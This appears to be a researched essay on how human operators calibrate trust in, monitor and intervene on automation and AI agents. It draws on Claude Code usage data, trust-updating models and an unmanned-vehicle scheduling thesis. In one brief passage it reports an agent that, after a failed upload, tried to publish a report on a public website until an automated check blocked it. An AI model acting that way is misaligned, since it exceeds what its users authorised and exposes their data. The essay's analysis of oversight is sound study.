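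Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default, and the low human detection rate was central to its case. The automated check blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment. Anthropic's purpose doesn't make the figures wrong, but they compare the check with testers who mostly weren't reading carefully. In its earlier article, the company acknowledged that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. In both articles, it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

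### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compared people with different amounts of experience of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.)

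Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise agents. New users approve each step, while experienced users watch the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less enthusiastic, saying that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

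Even the small increase in interruptions may not show closer monitoring. A user who must approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, so interruptions should rise when approval prompts disappear. Longer turns also leave more opportunities to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that the agent took about 5 actions per instruction for novices and 12 for experts. The paper's categories reflect knowledge of the task, not experience with the agent, but if experienced users' turns were longer by the same ratio, interruptions per action would have fallen from about 1 per 100 to 0.75.

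Users interrupted the agent for different reasons. In 32% of cases, they were supplying missing technical context or corrections, while in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In other cases, they already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings push new users towards approving each action. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

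Users don't seem to give up all kinds of control equally. In about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, they made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. This division can be efficient because checking a plan once may prevent many wrong actions.

Reviewing plans works less well when the agent departs from them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. An automated check blocked the attempt, but a person who had approved only the original upload would have had no chance to object.

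Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people get worse at supervising agents the longer they do it, because they lose skills and awareness of what the system is doing. In the cost calculation, this lowers *d*, the share of errors that a check catches. Each check is then worth less, so even an operator who correctly estimates how often the system fails has less reason to check. Operators could therefore check less as they gain experience, even if their trust doesn't grow. This can't be tested with the Claude Code data, which show how often experienced users step in but not how many errors they miss.

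Whether experienced users supervise less depends partly on which actions matter. They can often correct a bad edit after testing the code, so it may be reasonable to let the agent make the edit and then review the result. Interrupting the agent is less useful when a command deletes data or emails a customer, because the damage may be done before anyone reacts. In a separate sample, drawn from customers' own software, Anthropic classified only 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible. A user could sensibly keep an approval prompt for these actions and stop approving the rest, but letting the agent run without any manual approval removes the prompt for irreversible actions too.

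## When operators stop seeing the evidence

Operators find errors by checking, so those who check less see less evidence about whether checking less was wise. The delta rule and most other updating rules assume that the operator learns whether each output was right. But operators who stop checking may count the errors they miss as successes, and those who stop using the automation may never learn that it has improved.

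### Counting unchecked outputs as correct

Suppose the ship classifier is right 90% of the time. The operator checks one label in five, chosen at random, and takes every unchecked label to be correct. In 1,000 labels there are 100 errors. The operator checks 200 labels, finds 20 errors and never hears about the other 80. Twenty errors in 1,000 labels look like 98% reliability. In general,

experienced reliability = 1 − *c*(1 − *R*)

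where *R* is the true reliability and *c* is the share of labels the operator checks. More experience doesn't correct the mistake. A fast learner reaches 98% sooner than a slow one, but both settle around it.

An operator who expects 98% reliability has less reason to check than one who expects 90%. If they reduce their checks in proportion to the errors they expect, the evidence soon almost vanishes:

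| Share of labels checked | Errors found per 1,000 labels | Errors that go through | Experienced reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 80 | 98% |
| 4% | 4 | 96 | 99.6% |
| 0.8% | 0.8 | 99.2 | 99.92% |

The classifier is equally unreliable in every row, and it could even get worse while seeming to improve. If its reliability fell to 70% while the operator cut their checks from 20% to 5%, the reliability they experienced would rise from 98% to 98.5%.

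The operator mistakenly divides the errors by all the labels. Dividing by the 200 they checked gives 20/200, or 10%, which is the true error rate. This works at any rate of checking, as long as the operator picks labels at random. If they pick the ones that look doubtful, the error rate among the checked labels will be too high, and the true rate will lie between the two figures.

An operator who checks fewer labels learns more slowly, even if they count properly. Detecting a drop from 90% to 75% takes about 33 labels with known answers, as calculated earlier. An operator who checks one label in five would go through about 165 labels to get that many, and one who checks one in twenty would go through about 660, which is more than a shift and a half at 400 labels per shift.

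The example is extreme because it assumes that the operator never learns of any missed error. If the operator learned of half of the 80 missed errors, the automation would seem 94% reliable to them.

### Checking less after a good start

Operators who count only the labels they checked can still become too optimistic if early results determine how much they check later. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves this for anyone who averages what they have seen and samples less after a better start.

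For example, suppose many operators each check the first ten labels from the 90% reliable classifier. About 35% of them see no errors and check only ten more. The rest see at least one error and check 40 more. The first group's final estimates average 95%, the second group's 89%, and the overall average is 91%. The first group stays too optimistic because they collect little new evidence to dilute their error-free start.

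This bias is only 1 percentage point, compared with 8 for the operator who counted unchecked labels as correct, and Denrell notes that it fades as people collect more samples. Bayesian learners, who allow for the size of their sample, avoid the bias on average. But when outcomes and the prior are both normally distributed, most of these learners still end up with a belief above the prior mean, while a minority end up far enough below it to balance the average.

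### Giving up after bad luck

People who stop using something after a bad start tend to underestimate it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. People repeat what has worked, so they tend to reject options that at first look worse than they are.

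Experience corrects undeserved confidence in a classifier more readily than undeserved distrust, because operators who stop using the classifier no longer see its labels. For example, an operator who gets 80% of ships right alone might try a classifier on five ships and drop it if it gets fewer than four right. A 90% reliable classifier will fail this test about 8% of the time, and the operators who drop it will go on believing that it is worse than they are. A 70% reliable classifier will pass about 53% of the time, but the operators who keep it will go on seeing its errors and can change their minds.

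Denrell and March show that slower learning reduces the bias but has a drawback. If operators waited for 20 labels and applied the same 80% standard, only about 4% would drop the good classifier. But everyone who received the bad one would use it for at least 15 more ships and make 1.5 more errors on average than they would have made alone.

On his web page *Hot Stove Effect*, Jerker Denrell applies the same reasoning to trust between people. Someone who wrongly believes that others are untrustworthy avoids them, and so never discovers the mistake. He adds that other people can break the cycle, for instance when a boss tells an employee to do something the employee would have avoided. An employer could similarly require operators to try an abandoned system again after an update.

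Distrust does not always stop operators from seeing the evidence, though. In the last of the four pasteuriser experiments in his 1992 dissertation, Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. A suspicious operator who keeps using the system can discover that the suspicion was wrong. The same person could therefore come to underestimate the reliability of systems they have abandoned and overestimate the reliability of systems they use without checking.

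### Trust, self-confidence and the choice of control

Lee and Moray's 1994 study of trust and self-confidence showed that whether operators abandon automation depends partly on how well they think they can do the task by hand. The simulated plant had three controllers that people could run automatically or manually. Lee and Moray fitted a time-series model that predicted how people used each controller from their trust, self-confidence, earlier use and general bias. It accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance, depending on the controller. Earlier use may explain some of this fit, since people's last choice is a good predictor of their next one when they rarely switch. But Lee reports that the model also described people's behaviour in a further experiment with different faults, where their individual biases matched their general attitudes to automation.

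People can also stick with manual control when it is going badly. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) report that when disturbances made the plant hard to control by hand, very few operators switched to automatic control, and some kept manual control until the plant failed catastrophically. Switching took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so effort can't explain why they didn't switch. Operators did leave automatic control when it failed, but those faults had made it impossible to use.

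### A model of persistence and abrupt switching

Decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, describes how a preference builds up while a person deliberates, until it is strong enough to trigger a decision. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) applies the theory to a series of decisions, where each choice an operator makes can affect the evidence they have for the next.

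The operator has a belief, *B*, about how capable the automation is, and another about their own manual control. When they can see how an option is performing, their belief about it moves towards its true capability, *C*:

*B*ₙ = *B*ₙ₋₁ + (1/*b*₁)(*C*ₙ₋₁ − *B*ₙ₋₁)

This is a delta rule with a learning rate of 1/*b*₁. A clearer display has a lower *b*₁, so the operator learns faster. When they can't see how the option is performing, the belief drifts back towards its initial value, *I*:

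*B*ₙ = *B*ₙ₋₁ + (1/*b*₀)(*I* − *B*ₙ₋₁)

Trust, *T*, follows the belief about the automation with a further delay:

*T*ₙ = (1 − *s*)*T*ₙ₋₁ + *sB*ₙ + random noise

Self-confidence follows the belief about manual control by the same rule. A low *s* means more inertia. The operator's preference for automation, *P*, is trust minus self-confidence, so

*P*ₙ = (1 − *s*)*P*ₙ₋₁ + *s*(*A*ₙ − *M*ₙ) + random noise

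where *A* and *M* are the beliefs about automatic and manual control. An operator using automation switches to manual control only when *P* falls below −θ, and switches back only when it rises above θ. Between the two thresholds, they keep doing whatever they were doing.

The table shows a fault that lowers the automation's capability from 0.9 to 0.1, while manual capability and self-confidence stay at 0.5. It uses values that Gao and Lee chose for one of their conditions (*b*₁ = 2, *s* = 0.5 and θ = 0.27) and leaves out the noise.

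| Step | Trust | Preference for automation | Control in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0.90 | +0.40 | Automatic |
| 1 | 0.70 | +0.20 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.35 | −0.15 | Automatic |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.25 | Automatic |
| 5 | 0.19 | −0.31 | Manual |

An operator's preference for using the automation falls gradually, but they stop using it abruptly. At steps 3 and 4, they still use it even though they already trust it less than they trust themselves.

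Suppose someone repairs the automation immediately after step 5. If the operator can see it working, they return to it after five more steps. If they can't, and their initial belief was 0.9 with *b*₀ = 50, they take about 90 steps. With an initial belief of 0.7, they never return, because their preference levels off at 0.2, below the threshold. Random noise would sometimes bring them back sooner.

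The model's drift towards the initial belief is odd. The operator who returns after 90 steps has learned nothing about the repair, and would have returned at the same point if the automation were still broken. In the hot stove effect, by contrast, a bad impression stays in place.

### How well the model fits

Gao and Lee used a model to simulate 100 operators and compared them with 24 people who had run a pasteuriser in an experiment reported in 2002. Faults affected automatic control in some trials and manual control in others. Some participants heard a continuous sound that reflected the state of the plant, and the rest heard unrelated noise. Over 28 four-minute trials, the model accounted for 74%, 77%, 77% and 79% of the variance in the use of automatic control in the four conditions.

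The threshold was essential to the model's fit. Participants spent nearly every trial entirely in one mode. When Gao and Lee set the threshold, θ, to zero in one condition, the simulated operators switched constantly and the fit fell to 6%. With a very high threshold, the simulated operators never changed their initial choice, and the fit fell to 4%.

However, Gao and Lee set the model's parameters partly by fitting them to these same data, so the percentages don't show how well it would predict new behaviour. Its account of hidden evidence was also tested only in a limited way, because every trial began in automatic control, which gave participants a chance to see how the automation was working. Only manual control was hidden when they weren't using it.

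The results for manual control do fit the theory. In the condition with a meaningful sound and manual faults first, self-confidence dropped only slightly when manual control was faulty, but rose considerably when automation faults led people to take over and see how well they could perform. Initial beliefs also affected the model's fit more when evidence was hidden. Lowering the initial belief about automation from 1 to 0.2 reduced the fit in that condition only from 77% to 75%, while the same change for manual control reduced it to 29%.

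Gao and Lee tested hidden automation only by simulation. They suggest that it could explain why trust did not fully recover in one study after a pump's automation improved, while people in other studies promptly went back to using automation once it was repaired. This remains a hypothesis because the studies differed in other ways.

### When the evidence arrives anyway

Operators get caught in these traps only if their own choices control what they see. Gao and Lee contrast air traffic controllers, who can watch a radar even when they reject its information, with photocopier users, who can judge the automatic sorter only by using it. A classifier that displays its labels beside the operator's own is like the radar. An operator who has stopped relying on it can still notice that it has improved if they also learn the right answers.

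Showing people every outcome keeps the evidence they see from being selective, but they may still not use it. Participants in the AI assistant study by Biswas and colleagues saw whether the AI was right even when they had given the answer themselves, yet most of their reported expectations did not change.

Unchecked errors also distort an operator's expectations less when they later become obvious, as a navigation system's wrong turn usually does. For errors that stay hidden, an organisation can have someone check a random sample of outputs at a fixed rate, regardless of what the operator currently expects, and report errors as a share of the outputs checked. This would prevent both the miscounting and the decline in evidence after a good start.

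### Relying on AI without feedback

People who use AI for advice often can't see how accurate it is, so they may judge it by whether it agrees with them. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports three randomised experiments in which people's reliance on a model depended on how often it agreed with them on cases where they were highly confident. This effect changed once people learned how well the model performed overall, and it also depended on how confident they were in the cases where they disagreed with the model.

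Agreement can be a useful sign of accuracy, but only if people's confidence is justified. If there are two possible answers and the person and the model make independent errors, they will agree this often:

| Person's accuracy when confident | Agreement with a 90% accurate model | Agreement with a 60% accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 42% | 48% |

People who are usually right when they feel sure can recognise the better model without seeing the correct answers, because they will agree with it more often. But if they are wrong more often than right, they will agree more often with the worse model. Even experts can misjudge a model if they generalise from the cases they know to the ones they don't, where the model may be much less accurate.

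The AI may also influence the confidence that people use to judge it. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's stated confidence and could stay there after the AI was no longer involved. An operator who feels surer because the AI sounded sure would then treat its agreement as stronger evidence than it is.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent test of feedback. Students answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an assistant based on GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer each time. In one experiment with 420 students, the assistant was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all four. On the fifth, it always argued against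 a correct answer that the student was highly confident in. Some students saw only a recommendation, with no conversation. The table gives the percentage who adopted the wrong answer.

| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare recommendation, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare recommendation, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

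Students responded to the assistant's record only if they learned the correct answer after each question. Without feedback, neither difference between the columns was significant. In an earlier experiment, 128 students received no feedback, and the final question was one on which they had little confidence. They switched to the assistant's answer about 90% of the time, whether all, half or none of its previous answers had been right.

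Jones and colleagues conclude that reliance starts high and falls with evidence of errors, more than it grows with evidence of accuracy. That describes their first two experiments, but in the table, when the assistant had a good record, students who received feedback relied on it much more than those who did not (67% against 38%). The assistant was wrong on the last question, so learning accurately from its record made students more likely to be misled.

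The design also removed the cue that Lu and Yin studied. The assistant agreed with each student on half of the first four questions, and the student had been wrong on half of them, so students could not use agreement to judge its accuracy. People with some knowledge of the subject might do better in ordinary use. Students in the earlier no-feedback experiment did rate the assistant that was always right as making fewer errors than the others, but this perception did not affect their reliance on the last question. Five questions may also be too few to show what people would learn from months of use.

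In practice, people often get no feedback on advice for the same reasons they find it useful. Jones and colleagues point out that people tend to ask AI about things they don't know, which makes it hard for them to spot errors. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear, and a failed job application has many possible causes besides bad advice. Some historical or personal questions never get a definite answer.

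Delayed feedback causes problems even when it is clear. If the ship-checker learns the true identity of each vessel five shifts later, they will handle 2,000 labels before the first evidence of a fault reaches them. If reliability has dropped from 90% to 75%, about 500 of those labels will be wrong instead of 200. If the developer has updated the classifier in the meantime, the evidence will also be about a version the operator no longer uses.

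## A model of expectations in supervising unmanned vehicles, and its test

An operator's expectations affect how often they step in, and stepping in can change how well the automation performs, which then changes their expectations. In a 2013 thesis, Clare built a model of this loop and tested it on people supervising simulated unmanned vehicles. Unlike operators in Gao and Lee's model, who can switch the automation off, those in Clare's model can only guide it.

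### The task

The operator supervises three aircraft and a boat that search a map for hidden targets. An automated scheduler proposes which tasks to do, and the vehicles divide them among themselves. The operator identifies targets, approves strikes on hostile ones and answers messages. The operator can also intervene in the search by asking for a new schedule or creating a "search task" that directs the vehicles to part of the map.

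Operators can help by intervening, because the scheduler plans only a short way ahead and may neglect distant areas. In a test mission where the operator accepted every schedule and created no search tasks, the vehicles covered 56.2% of the map in 20 minutes. In an earlier experiment, thirty people who were free to intervene ran 60 missions. Coverage averaged 61.7% across all the missions and 76.6% in the best 11.

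The model divides the map into 4,150 cells and measures performance as the number of new cells the vehicles search each second, rather than as a proportion of correct answers.

### How the loop works

The vehicles' actual performance is

*R* = (unsearched cells / 4,150) × (2.9 + *H*)

With the scheduler alone, the vehicles would search 2.9 new cells per second at the start of a mission. *H* is what the operator adds to or takes away from that rate. The rate falls during every mission because the vehicles increasingly pass over cells they have already searched.

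In the model, operators notice changes in performance late because information about *R* passes through three delays of 50 seconds each before it becomes perceived performance, *P*. The operator notices about 8% of a sudden change within 50 seconds and 58% within 150 seconds.

Expected performance, *E*, then drifts towards perceived performance:

d*E*/d*t* = (*P* − *E*) / 190

Clare calls this a "floating anchor", because the operator judges the scheduler against a starting value that moves. The formula is the delta rule in continuous time. If perceived performance holds steady, the expectation moves 47% of the way toward it in two minutes. Clare adapted the formula from the work of John Sterman, a system dynamics researcher who used the same kind of smoothing in the 1980s to model how people forecast inflation and energy use from past figures.

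The operator compares the two quantities, and the percentage shortfall is the perceived performance gap:

*G* = (*E* − *P*) / *E*

A larger gap makes the scheduler seem less capable. Its perceived capability, *C*, is

*C* = 1 / (1 + exp[12(*G* − 0.13)])

which is 83% when there is no gap, 50% when the gap is 13%, and 12% when it is 30%. Trust, *T*, moves slowly towards perceived capability:

d*T*/d*t* = (*C* − *T*) / 410

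Operators who trust the scheduler less create more search tasks. The number they create in two minutes, *S*, and the resulting contribution to performance are

*S* = 1.9 + 6.1 / (1 + exp[8(*T* − 0.25)])

*H* = 3 / (1 + exp[−2.4(*S* − 2.85)]) − 1

At 88% trust, an operator creates 1.9 search tasks in two minutes and makes the search 0.7 cells per second slower than the scheduler alone. At 25% trust, they create 5 and make it 2 cells per second faster. The operator's contribution shrinks if they are busy more than about 70% of the time, and reaches zero when they have no spare time.

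The loop tends to correct poor performance, since a shortfall lowers trust and leads the operator to intervene. But the floating anchor weakens this correction, because as the operator gets used to poor performance, the shortfall shrinks and they have less reason to intervene.

### A high first expectation wears off

Suppose an operator begins with 88% trust and expects 6 new cells per second, but perceives a steady 3. (Holding perceived performance steady leaves out the effect of the operator's own interventions.) The equations give these results:

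| Minutes | Expectation (cells per second) | Gap | Trust | Search tasks per two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 50% | 88% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 35% | 67% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 22% | 54% | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 13% | 50% | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 4% | 57% | 2.3 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 0% | 75% | 2.0 |

The gap is widest at the start, but trust takes six minutes to reach its lowest point. By then most of the excess expectation is gone, so trust begins to recover even though the scheduler is performing no better. An operator needs to create about 2.6 search tasks in two minutes to do better than the scheduler alone, and this operator does so only briefly, around the sixth minute.

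### The argument and its premises

Clare's hypothesis is that performance should improve if operators start with appropriate trust and expectations, or adjust them faster because they get better feedback. It rests on five premises:

1. Operators start with a level of trust and an expectation that influence them for much of a mission.
2. They adjust both slowly.
3. They trust the scheduler less when it falls short of what they expect.
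4. They intervene more when they trust it less.
5. Intervening improves the performance of this system.

If all five are true, operators who start out trusting the scheduler too much will waste part of a 20-minute mission before they intervene enough, so a better initial level of trust should help.

Whether faster adjustment helps depends on whether trust or expectations adjust faster. In the example above, halving the time constant for trust, from 410 to 205 seconds, makes trust fall to 34% and raises the peak to 3.9 search tasks in two minutes. Halving the time constant for expectations, from 190 to 95 seconds, has the opposite effect because the operator accepts the poor performance sooner. Trust never falls below 63%, and search tasks peak at 2.2. The hypothesis does not distinguish between the two, but in the model's equations an operator with a high standard does better by holding on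 to it.

The fifth premise is also open to doubt. Clare estimated the effect of search tasks by comparing groups of missions in the earlier experiment. People created 4.4 search tasks in two minutes in the best missions and 2.4 in the worst, but those who created more may also have put them in better places. The curve also fails for an operator who creates no search tasks. It implies that this operator would slow the search by a full cell per second, but the operator who never intervened achieved the baseline of 2.9.

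Intervening more often doesn't help beyond a certain point. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) found that rapid replanning raised operators' workload and made the whole system perform worse. Clare also applied a version of the model to an experiment in which pairs of people supervised 24 search-and-rescue robots. Those who rarely took over a robot found the fewest victims, but those who took over most often found no more than those who did so moderately often.

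### What the fit to earlier missions shows

Clare chose the time constants by adjusting the model until it reproduced the average behaviour in the earlier experiment. Participants in that experiment had not rated their expectations, perceived performance or trust. The only related measure was their satisfaction with the scheduler's plans, which they rated once after each mission. More satisfied participants tended to create fewer search tasks (a correlation of −0.39), and Clare used satisfaction as a proxy for trust.

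The model accounted for 98% of the variation in the area covered over time. But coverage is a weak test of how the model represents expectations, because it always rises quickly and then levels off. In the mission without interventions, the model accounted for 99% of the variation even with every part that represents the operator switched off. Search tasks are a better test because they depend directly on trust. For these, the model accounted for 40% of the variation in the average across all missions, 35% in the best missions and 1% in the worst.

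The fitted starting expectations are hard to take literally. They were 4 cells per second for the worst missions, 6.25 for the best and 9.8 for all missions together. Very different starting values probably fit the data about equally well, although a middle group of missions could have pulled the overall figure up. At 9.8 cells per second, the vehicles would search the entire map in seven minutes. The 190 seconds is therefore better understood as a setting that makes the model fit the data than as a measurement of how fast people revise their expectations.

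### The experiment

To test the model's predictions, Clare recruited 48 students and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with an average age of 23. Each supervised two 20-minute missions. Every two minutes, a small window prompted them to rate from 1 to 7 how well the system was performing, how well they expected it to be performing, and how much they trusted the scheduler. These ratings removed the need for a proxy, though a single question is still a rough measure of trust.

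Clare tried to change trust, expectations and the speed of feedback separately. Before the practice mission, a third of participants read six favourable comments by earlier users of the scheduler, a third read six unfavourable ones, and the rest read none. During the missions, a graph compared the area covered so far with a reference line. Half of the participants had a demanding line and the others had an easy one. In one of each person's two missions, the graph showed progress two minutes late.

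| What varied | Predicted area covered | Difference found |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable, no or favourable comments | 68.6%, 62.7%, 60.3% | None (*p* = .98) |
| Demanding or easy reference line | 67.5%, 62.7% | None (*p* = .96) |
| Immediate or delayed graph | 66.1%, 63.1% | None (*p* = .49) |

Participants covered 63.0% of the map on average, and 83% of missions did better than the mission in which the operator never intervened. This supports the idea that people can improve on the scheduler, but none of the three changes affected how much they did so.

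The delay was a weak test of faster feedback, because people could also see the searched area on the map. But it did affect other results, as participants correctly reclassified 71% of unknown targets with the immediate graph and 53% with the delayed one.

### Favourable and unfavourable comments

Favourable comments raised trust. After the practice mission, people who had read them rated their trust 14% higher than people who had read none and 21% higher than people who had read unfavourable ones. During the missions, these differences averaged 15% and 24%. Unfavourable comments did not significantly lower trust compared with no comments. In Barg-Walkow and Rogers's experiments, by contrast, the low stated reliability had the lasting effect.

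Clare suggests that people may raise their trust because of what others tell them, but lower it only after working with the automation themselves. The timing could also explain the result. Participants first rated their trust after a 15-minute practice mission. By then, even those who had read no comments could have seen the scheduler make odd choices, so the unfavourable comments may have added nothing to what participants learned from practice.

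By the end of the experiment, the three groups no longer differed significantly in trust. This may mean that experience had replaced the first impression, as the model assumes. But the final measure was a 12-question survey instead of the single rating, and with 16 people per group it could have missed a real difference.

The comments also changed expectations. During the missions, people who had read favourable comments expected 13% better performance than those who had read unfavourable ones. The model doesn't allow for this, because it treats starting trust and starting expectations as separate. In the model, a higher expectation widens the gap and so lowers trust. In the experiment, trust and expectations rose together, presumably because people who hear that a scheduler is good expect more of it and trust it more.

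### A demanding reference line

Clare told participants that the reference line on the graph showed the average of previous users. In fact, the demanding line showed the average of the best group of missions, which had covered 76.6% of the map, and the easy line showed the average of the worst group, which had covered 53.2%. The demanding line was supposed to raise expectations, widen the gap and lead people to intervene more.

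The demanding line lowered expectations. People with the easy line rated expected performance 7% higher and perceived performance 9% higher than people with the demanding line. Trust and the gap between the two ratings did not differ significantly. After the missions, people with the demanding line were 30% less confident in their performance, and 79% of them wrote about pressure or frustration, compared with 13% of the others. One participant stopped looking at the graph because they were always below the line.

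The result partly depends on what "expect" means. In the model, an expectation is a standard for how well the system should be doing, but the ratings could also reflect a forecast of how well it will do. Someone who falls behind a demanding line may accept it as the standard and still forecast a poor result, so their standard could rise while their rating falls.

The rating scale is also a problem because it runs from "extremely poor" to "extremely well". If two people both expect to cover 63% of the map, one may rate this as good if the line shows 53%, and the other as poor if it shows 77%. Asking participants to estimate the final percentage would have avoided this.

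By chance, the people with the easy line also played video games more often, and frequent players rated both expected and perceived performance higher. Some of the apparent effect of the line may therefore come from this imbalance between the groups.

Clare later reran the model, assuming that the demanding line had raised expectations by 13% instead of 56%, and its predictions then came close to the areas people covered. But the 13% was a nonsignificant difference in the gap between ratings (*p* = .75), and the expectations themselves had fallen. The revised run gives the model little support, because it shows only that the predicted effect is small when the assumed change in expectations is small enough.

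### The gap over time

Across all participants, ratings of perceived performance fell during the missions, and those of expected performance fell more slowly. The gap between them grew to about 10%, while trust declined. Clare's loop requires this pattern for a shortfall to reduce trust. The pattern also suggests that people revise their expectations more slowly than their view of current performance, although the fall in expectations was only marginally significant (*p* = .07).

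The fitted model differs from the ratings at the start of a mission. It begins with an expectation of 9.8 cells per second, but the vehicles can search at most 4.9, so the gap starts at 50% or more and then shrinks. The rated gap started small and grew. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a difference in scale can't easily explain why the gaps change in opposite directions.

A gap of around 10% can arise without a high anchor. If performance falls by a constant fraction, λ, each second, the gap predicted by the floating-anchor equation eventually settles at 190λ. With an average search speed of 3.6 cells per second, as in the earlier experiment, λ is 3.6/4,150 and the gap settles at about 16%. Even an operator whose first expectation was perfectly accurate would develop this gap, because their expectation would lag behind the falling performance.

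The vehicles find less new ground because less is left, so the fall in performance also doesn't show that the scheduler has become less capable. An operator who understood this would expect the slowdown and have no reason to lose trust. The floating anchor can't represent such an operator because it is based only on past performance and doesn't account for expected changes.

The averages also don't show that the gap caused the loss of trust. Both changed steadily over 20 minutes, but tiredness and boredom might have too. Participants' comments provide some further support. Several wrote that they lost trust when the scheduler failed to assign a task or chose a route they did not expect, but they were reacting to particular decisions rather than to a shortfall in area covered.

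### The result for gamers

Clare then looked separately at the 18 participants who played video games at least once a week. Gamers who had read unfavourable comments covered 66.0% of the map, and those who had read favourable ones covered 59.6%. The gamers who had read unfavourable comments also trusted the scheduler less, asked for new schedules more often and created more search tasks, as the model predicts.

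Clare, Cummings and Repenning published the priming results in a journal in 2015 as *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. In the abstract, they report that lowering gamers' initial trust improved performance by 10%, and conclude that priming had a "substantial impact on system performance". They don't mention there that comments made no difference to area covered across all participants, or that the difference among gamers was only marginally significant (*p* = .086). The 10% is a relative improvement, equivalent to 6.4 percentage points.

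This is weak evidence. It comes from five gamers who had read unfavourable comments and six who had read favourable ones, and the analysis treats their 22 missions as separate observations. Two missions by the same person are likely to resemble each other, so the uncertainty is greater than the *p*-value suggests. Clare also decided to examine gamers as a subgroup only after finding that gaming was related to how busy people were and that the reference-line groups were unbalanced. With enough subgroups to choose from, one is likely to show a difference this large by chance.

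If the comments helped gamers but made no difference overall, the other participants must have shown the opposite tendency. If each group averaged the overall 63.0%, the non-gamers would have covered about 62% after unfavourable comments and 65% after favourable ones. Clare found no significant difference among non-gamers, so this reversal may well be noise, but the difference among gamers could be noise too.

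Clare's explanation is that gamers tend to trust automation too much and are used to manipulating it, so unfavourable comments both corrected their trust and reminded them of a familiar way to respond. Gamers did report more trust, but the correlation was weak (0.22). The earlier study by Cummings and colleagues complicates this account, because people with video game experience collaborated more with the automation and performed better as a result.

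For non-gamers, the argument seems to fail at the fourth premise. Comments changed how much they said they trusted the scheduler, but not how often they intervened.

### Mistaken strikes

Unfavourable comments may have done harm that the model doesn't measure. In 14 of the 96 missions, the operator destroyed a friendly target, or a hostile one when the rules forbade it. In 11 of those missions, the operator had read unfavourable comments.

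This result is harder to dismiss as chance than the one for gamers. Since each person supervised two missions, the 14 missions involved at least eight people, including at least six who had read unfavourable comments. If eight people made all the mistakes and the comments had no effect, the probability that six or more of them would have read unfavourable comments is about 1%. However, Clare compared many outcomes, and this is only one of them.

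Clare thinks these participants probably had less attention to spare. They took 61% longer to answer one message and 46% longer to answer another than people who had read favourable comments, though the groups did not differ on three similar measures. If they were watching the scheduler more closely, they might have missed an instruction about when to strike. The comments these participants read may therefore have shifted errors to a more serious part of the job, which would not show in the area covered.

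### Did lower trust make missions succeed?

Clare also compared the 17 missions that covered the most ground (75.6% on average) with the 15 that covered the least (49.6%). Trust began lower in the successful missions and stayed about level, while in the unsuccessful ones it began higher and fell until trust no longer differed between the two groups. Clare takes this as support for the hypothesis, interpreting it to mean that the successful operators understood the scheduler's flaws from the start, while the others understood them too late.

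Lower trust may have helped operators succeed, but comparing successes with failures can't establish that. A skilled operator might both notice the scheduler's flaws early and place search tasks well, in which case lower trust would be a sign of skill, not a cause of success. Poor performance could also have caused the fall in trust during unsuccessful missions. That would not explain why trust began higher in those missions, but the groups' average trust over the whole mission did not differ significantly (*p* = .30), so the evidence is the difference in trends. The comparison also leaves out the 64 missions in the middle, which would show whether trust predicts performance in general.

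The comments are a better test of whether trust affects area covered, because Clare randomly assigned people to read them. They produced a clear difference in trust and no difference in area covered, which counts against a large effect of trust but not a small one. Clare's predictions assumed that starting trust would be about 45% higher after favourable comments than after unfavourable ones, but the measured difference was 21%. With about half the assumed difference in trust, the effect on area covered might also be half the prediction, or about 4 percentage points. If area covered varied as much in these missions as in the gamers' missions, the margin of error would be more than 4 points, so the experiment could have missed an effect of that size.

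### When the scheduler is better

Lower trust can help in this task only because operators can improve on the scheduler's plans. If the scheduler planned well across the whole map, the same search tasks would waste the vehicles' time, and the operators who trusted it most would do best. Even with the existing scheduler, the model predicts that performance peaks when starting trust is between 25% and 50%, and that people who start with less trust than that intervene so often that they overload themselves.

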